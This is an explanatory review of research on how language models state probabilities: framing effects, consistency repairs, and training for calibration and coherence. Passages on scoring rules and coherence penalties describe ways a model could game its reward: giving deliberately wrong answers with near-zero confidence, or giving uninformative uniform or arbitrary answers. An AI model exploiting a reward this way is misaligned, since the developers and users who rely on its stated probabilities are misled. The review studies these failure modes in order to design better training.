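After one round of repair, a model's answers can still break the rule used to repair them. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a claim, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. The program repairs the first answer using the second, which gives about 0.55. If asked the second question, it repairs that answer using the third, which gives about 0.65. The two repaired answers still disagree. A program can avoid this by repairing all the related answers together and storing the results, but the answer to a later question outside that set may contradict them.

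Repair also quickly becomes expensive. Applying all ten of Paleka and colleagues' rules to one question would take 49 model calls, including those that write the related questions. Four rounds would take 49⁴ calls, almost 5.8 million, and would cost an estimated $2,500 per question even with a cheap model. The researchers therefore tested only the three rules in the table.

### Leaving information out

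A user who asks about rain may add a gut estimate of 70%. Remarks like this made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. A program could tell the model to disregard the remark or send the question to a new session without it. Brian Christian and Matan Mazor distinguish these approaches in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on discrimination and models' tendency to agree with users. A model told to disregard information has to work out what it would have answered without it, which is unnecessary if the program leaves the information out.

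Jhang's hindsight test shows that the two approaches can give different numbers. It used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one version, the model predicted an outcome without knowing what had happened. In the other, it was told the outcome but had to set it aside and predict "from the situation alone". People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how probable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

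The models leaned the other way, giving an outcome a lower probability when told to set it aside than when they had never seen it. The difference was 4.0 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning and 1.9 points with low reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave lower probabilities. When Jhang kept the question about the past but dropped the instruction to ignore the outcome, Claude's probabilities rose by 3.9 points. The instruction therefore changed the answers, but it didn't reproduce those the models gave without seeing the outcome.

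The models may have overcorrected, though Jhang points out that the two versions also worded their questions differently and that the situations come from a public collection the models may have seen in training. Asking for five estimates changed the difference for Gemini with high reasoning from −4.0 points to +0.5. Asking for several estimates helped in few other places in the study, and it made GPT-OSS-120B much worse at confirming an outcome it had just read.

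Leaving information out requires someone to decide what is irrelevant. A filter that removes the user's gut feeling might also remove a storm warning. Asking the question both with and without a doubtful passage avoids having to settle whether it is relevant, because the difference between the answers shows how much the passage affects them. A filter also can't remove what a model learned in training. Jhang cites *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), which reports that models have a limited ability to forecast past events as if they didn't know the results.

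### When the frame is evidence

All of these remedies assume that the frame shouldn't affect the answer, which is wrong when a person's choice of words is evidence about the outcome. Suppose a client asks, "How likely is it that the sale will fall through?" If clients ask this twice as often about sales that later fail as about sales that go ahead, the question doubles the odds of failure. A model that would otherwise give 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should give 33% (odds of 2 to 4). Averaging in the answer to "How likely is the sale to go ahead?", which the client didn't ask, would discard that evidence.

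The same problem affects some tests of framing. In one example, Hwang and colleagues describe an online post as "unsafe for people" in one version of a dilemma and as "a contested idea raising an open debate" in another, and treat the two as the same facts seen through different values. But a moderator who trusts the first description has more reason to remove the post than one who trusts the second, so a model that changes its decision isn't necessarily making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that advice in their own scenarios may reasonably vary when the user's preferences are unclear.

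Counterbalancing is easiest to justify when a program writes the questions, because if a template produces "How likely is the sale to fall through?" for every sale, the wording carries no information about any one of them. For questions that people write, the program could query the model separately about what the user seems to know or fear, then either include the answer as evidence or leave it out.

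Using a single standard wording, by contrast, hides how much the answer depends on framing. A weather service that always asks about rain and mentions it first would get an average of 0.75 in the invented table. Its answers would look stable, and nobody would notice that asking about dry weather instead lowers the figure by 15 points. A fixed wording is still useful for comparing Monday with Tuesday if the bias is about the same on both days, but it is less useful for deciding whether the chance of rain exceeds 70%.

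### What a study should report

A reader can't judge an average without knowing the spread of the answers. For the rain example, a full report would give the average of 0.65, the range from 0.50 to 0.80, and the effects of asking about dry weather (15 points) and of the order (5 points). It would also include the exact prompts, the text before them, and how the program turned each response into a number.

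Framing effects also need to be compared with a baseline. Zhang and colleagues used the 7.1% of recommendations that changed when they repeated the same prompt, and Hwang and colleagues used ordinary rewording. Adding vivid details changed 17.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's decisions, slightly less than the 18.5% changed by rewording without such details.

Missing answers deserve more attention than they usually get, because dropping an incomplete item without comment can hide that a result depends on it. Jhang's hindsight test had 90 situations, but for Gemini 3.8 Flash with low reasoning, only 89 had all the answers needed to compare the two formats. On those 89, asking for five estimates raised the measured shift by 1.6 points, a statistically significant increase. When the missing answers were replaced with the least favourable possible values, the increase fell to 1.1 points and was no longer significant.

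Where right answers exist, a study should report accuracy as well as consistency, before and after a remedy. Judged only on the negation rule, Paleka and colleagues' repaired forecaster would have looked like a clear success. Studies should also report the number of calls per question, the model version and the reasoning setting, since a remedy that needs 49 calls may be less useful than spending the same money on a better model. If researchers try several wordings, averages or repairs, they should say which one they had chosen before seeing the results. Publishing the separate answers lets others combine them differently.

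## Training models to give calibrated and coherent probabilities

Asking a question in twelve versions takes twelve times as much computation per answer. A developer who can change the model can instead train it to state better probabilities the first time. Most training of this kind aims at calibration and uses questions with known answers. Training for coherence doesn't need known answers, but researchers have tested it much less.

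### Turning a scoring rule into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and other checkable questions, a standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages models to guess when they are uncertain. A wrong guess scores no lower than "I don't know", even if the model states 99% confidence in it.

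Mehul Damani and colleagues changed the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model states a confidence *q* with each answer. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*z* − (*q* − *z*)².

The second term is the squared error that the Brier score averages. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly.

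| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward | Expected reward for correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.2375 | 0.60 |

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The reward for correctness alone, in the last column, is the same at every stated confidence, so it does not train the model to state any doubt.

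The new reward also has to encourage correct answers. If the model has probability *p* of being right and states *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so answers that are more likely to be right still get a higher expected reward.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, could reward a model for deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence near zero. For example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would have an expected reward of 0.5 minus an expected penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn exactly 0. The honest attempt would have the higher expected reward only if its chance of being right were above about 65%.

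These calculations describe the best possible result of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore describes RLCR as an incentive for calibration rather than a guarantee of it. Training may fall short of this result, and users may ask questions unlike those in the training data.

### Models that keep saying 95%

In later experiments, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used RLCR to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The ECE fell, but the AUROC did not improve, so the model's confidence became no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard collection of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

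The cause seems to be that models use few different numbers before this training starts. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three open models, and fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes. Suppose a model is right half the time on some type of question, but states 0.95 in 98% of its answers and 0.50 in the other 2%. Stating 0.50 would get a higher reward, but in a batch of 32 answers, the model has a 52% chance of never stating it. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards any number is proportional to how often the model already states it, so training rarely reinforces the numbers that would most improve the model's calibration.

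*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a run in which this kind of reward had no visible effect on confidence. Over 437 training steps on trivia questions, the average confidence of Qwen3-14B stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. The ECE changed only because accuracy varied between batches, ranging from 0.121 when the model got 81% of the answers right to 0.222 when it got 69% right. The researchers had done little tuning, so the run shows only that this reward doesn't easily produce calibration. Starting from the same model, they reached an ECE of 0.031 on trivia with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples that state the desired confidence.

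Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches in CalibSFT, which uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to state a wider range of probabilities before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target probability. The target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones still does best by stating 0.6, while a model that can tell them apart does better by stating higher numbers for the right ones. The training examples include the same number of answers for each target, and the model learns to reproduce the reasoning only from right answers.

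Wang and colleagues tested CalibSFT with RLCR and four other methods of reinforcement learning for confidence. They report better calibration and discrimination with all five methods, and similar accuracy, across 16 question sets, some of which tested general reasoning although the training used mathematics. Another successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), has the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer, and uses both statements in training.

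Results on unfamiliar questions are less favourable to RLCR. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it with a new method, CARE, in models trained on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several documents. The researchers first recalibrated both methods' confidences with a curve that preserves their order. RLCR then had the lower ECE on HotpotQA, but CARE did as well or better on average across six other collections covering mathematics, science, common sense and trivia. CARE also had the lowest or joint-lowest Brier score in every comparison. CARE's developers ran these tests themselves, but the loss of RLCR's calibration advantage on new topics is what one would expect if the model had learned how often it is right on one kind of question.

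### A small model that corrects a larger one

Outsiders can't retrain most commercial models, but they can train a second model to correct their forecasts. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) built one from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. It takes a forecasting question and another model's stated probability, and returns a corrected probability and a measure of its uncertainty.

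The calibrator expresses both as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have an average of 0.6, but their standard deviations are about 0.20 and 0.07. Beta(3, 2) suits a question on which informed people might reasonably say anything from 40% to 80%, while Beta(30, 20) suits one on which most would say 55% to 65%. In practice, the calibrator mixes five such curves so that it can also represent opinions that cluster around different probabilities.

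The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide to make the curve. If an event happens, the usual logarithmic loss is −log 0.6 for both distributions, because both have a mean of 0.6. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts. The forecasting platform Metaculus publishes how many people gave each probability. Polymarket has only a market price, so they used the range of prices over time instead. This is a weaker measure of disagreement, because a price can also move in response to news that everyone interprets the same way.

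Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions that closed before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that closed between August 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training data ended. They excluded Metaculus and Polymarket questions about sports, weather and cryptocurrency, which they considered hard to model. They report that the calibrator's forecasts were generally better calibrated and more accurate than those of standard corrections and of models fine-tuned for forecasting. Its measure of uncertainty also predicted forecasting errors better than a model's stated confidence did. The gains carried over to questions from Kalshi, a third platform.

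The calibrator uses both the question and the original probability, so it can improve discrimination as well as calibration. It could learn, for example, that dramatic events proposed on prediction websites rarely happen. Part of its success may therefore come from acting as a second forecaster. It corrects the probability for each question separately, and its training objective does not require the corrected probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1.

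### Teaching a model to predict its own success rate

Sampling many answers can reveal more about a model's reliability than asking it for a probability, but it takes a lot of compute. Distillation trains a model to produce in one step what a slower procedure computes. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B, the small model that gave near-maximum confidence to 98% of its trivia answers, and registered the plan before collecting the evaluation data.

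The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The target confidence for each question ranged from 5% if none of the ten answers was right to 95% if all were. Cacioli describes the targets as coming from the model's self-consistency, but calculating them requires an answer key. If the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, its answers are perfectly consistent, but the target is 5%.

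The experiment trained the model only on questions whose most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn false answers. This left 1,107 questions, of which 963 had a target of 95%, so the training data contained almost no examples of low confidence. On new trivia questions, the model's AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, the experiment had failed and should stop.

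Cacioli then ran an unplanned version that used all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. The AUROC was 0.501 in a control run with the targets shuffled among the questions, so the improvement came from the content of the targets, not merely from practice at writing confidences. But the model now used essentially two numbers. It stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right. Replacing these numbers with 22% and 77% would correct the calibration on this sample, but it wouldn't add any confidence levels in between.

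Accuracy fell to 49.7%, about as far as in the planned version. Since the planned version trained only on right answers, learning false answers can't fully explain the drop. On multiple-choice exam questions, which the training didn't include, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Cacioli treats the rescue as exploratory and says it needs replication.

### Training that has made answers more coherent

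Training for accuracy should improve coherence to some extent. The true probabilities are coherent, so if every answer is within 5 percentage points of the truth, no one betting against the answers can guarantee a profit of more than 0.05 per unit staked. Andrews reports that, in a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced violations on the coherence tests of Paleka and colleagues, although the training did not target coherence.

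Andrews also describes experiments that trained for coherence more directly. In 2023, Betz and Richardson made models trained on artificial data more coherent by training them further on their own output. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that language models broke a rule about future beliefs, under which a forecaster who expects, on average, to say 70% tomorrow should already say 70% today. They reduced the violations by fine-tuning on a measure of self-consistency. These experiments show that training can improve particular kinds of coherence, but they don't test every constraint that probability theory puts on a set of answers.

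### Proposed objectives for coherence

Andrews proposes covering all the constraints at once by using the guaranteed betting profit as a training penalty. Software would generate events with known logical relations, ask the model for their probabilities, and solve the linear program to find the bettor's largest guaranteed profit. The Canberra pair would get a penalty of 0.15. The method doesn't require known outcomes, so it could also use questions about the distant future. A second model could search for questions that expose larger violations.

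Adding this penalty to a reward for accuracy doesn't give a forecaster with coherent beliefs a reason to misreport them. Such a forecaster's honest reports incur no penalty and also get the best expected Brier score. Andrews proposes the idea but reports no training run. Andrews and Sarkar also suggest it as a reward for whole sets of answers, but don't test it either.

It would matter whether the program asks the questions together or in separate sessions. GPT-OSS-120B was already almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 stock questions together. A model trained only on questions asked together could learn to make each number fit the ones it had just written, while its answers in separate sessions stayed incoherent. Training on separate sessions would avoid this, but all the answers in a set would share one penalty, making it harder for training to identify which answer caused the incoherence.

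Another approach builds logical rules into the training objective. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Calanzone, Teso and Vergari as an example. If the answers are meant to be probabilities, a simple objective of this kind can penalise coherent ones. Suppose the rule is that heavy rain implies rain, and a model gives each a probability of 0.5. These answers are coherent, because it might be that any rain would be heavy. But an objective that treats them as independent would calculate the probability that the rule holds as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and penalise the model for falling short of 1. The model could escape the penalty by becoming certain that it will rain or that it won't rain heavily. The betting penalty avoids this problem because it is zero for every coherent set of probabilities.

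Consistency training extends the same idea to wording. Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways and applying the penalty to all the answers together, so that a model is penalized for giving 0.7 to one wording and 0.4 to another. He cites a 2026 position paper in which Pres and colleagues argue more generally for training language models to give consistent answers to related inputs.

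LawZero plans to train Scientist AI for more than coherence. The training objective, as Potash describes it, penalises inconsistent probabilities for the possible explanations of the evidence. Its only minimum is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the starting assumptions and the evidence by Bayes' theorem. A predictor that reached this minimum would give the same probability whether it answered directly or averaged over explanations. LawZero's researchers expect direct answers to be "potentially incoherent" in practice, which is partly why they include the averaging. Potash's results for ordinary models show how much incoherence the objective would have to remove, but not whether it can.

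### Coherent answers that carry no information

A model can most easily avoid a penalty for incoherence by giving answers that ignore the question. It can treat the possible outcomes as equally likely every time, like the system that Li and colleagues describe, which gives 1/3 to each of three labels and 2/3 to each negation. It can also be certain of one arbitrary scenario. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and whose answers to any set of questions about stocks are therefore coherent.

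Andrews therefore recommends the penalty only as an addition to other training signals. A Brier reward on questions with known outcomes would discourage both shortcuts on those questions, but it would have less influence on questions without known outcomes. A model could learn to give informative forecasts of next week's weather and still treat all the possible outcomes in 2100 as equally likely. Scientist AI's objective rules out both shortcuts in theory, because neither gives the Bayesian posterior, but in practice this depends on how close training gets to the objective's minimum.

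### Calibration gains that leave logical errors

Better calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's answers to related questions are consistent. According to Li and colleagues, Matta and colleagues found that interventions can reduce calibration error but leave logical violations unchanged. Matta and colleagues measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that agreed, and tested this measure on two-step questions. On such questions, confidence in the final answer should equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second step, given the first.

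One study compared Llama 3.1 70B with a version that had extra training on human feedback. The version with extra training had a lower calibration error (0.325 against 0.365), but its violations of the two-step rule were 15% larger and its AUROC was at chance. The results for step-by-step reasoning fit the study's summary less well. Telling a smaller Llama model to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its average violation of the two-step rule from 0.244 to 0.144, but hardly changed its sensitivity to rewording (0.498 before and 0.488 after). These results show that logical errors can persist when calibration improves, not that they always do. None of these interventions trained the model for calibration, and each comparison used only 200 questions per task.

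Jev is a closer case, because its developer describes its training as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Its probabilities for the three labels still added up to 1.14 on average. Li and colleagues also report an earlier audit in which the guaranteed betting profit was 0.081 for Jev and 0.141 to 0.205 for open language models without such training. Calibration training may have made Jev more coherent, but the systems differ in other ways, and the developer doesn't claim that Jev's answers to related questions will be consistent with each other.

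### Gains that depend on the wording

If every training question asks "How likely is your answer to be right?", a model may learn which numbers to give in response without changing its answers when asked how likely it is to be wrong. The repairs by Paleka and colleagues involved no training but had a similar problem, since enforcing one rule could increase failures on another.

Training can also change more than the probabilities a model states. In Cacioli's control run with shuffled targets, the model wrote such long explanations on the exam questions that only 66 of its 498 responses contained an answer the program could read. An evaluation limited to the trained question format would have missed this.

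Training on many wordings of the same question, as Andrews suggests, would probably help, but a model could learn to be consistent only on those wordings. A fair test would therefore include wordings left out of training. For example, researchers could train a model on questions about whether an event will happen, with answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and then ask whether the event will fail to happen, on a scale from 0 to 20 and after an unrelated question. They would also need to measure accuracy, because a model that always gave a probability of 50% to both questions would pass the consistency test.
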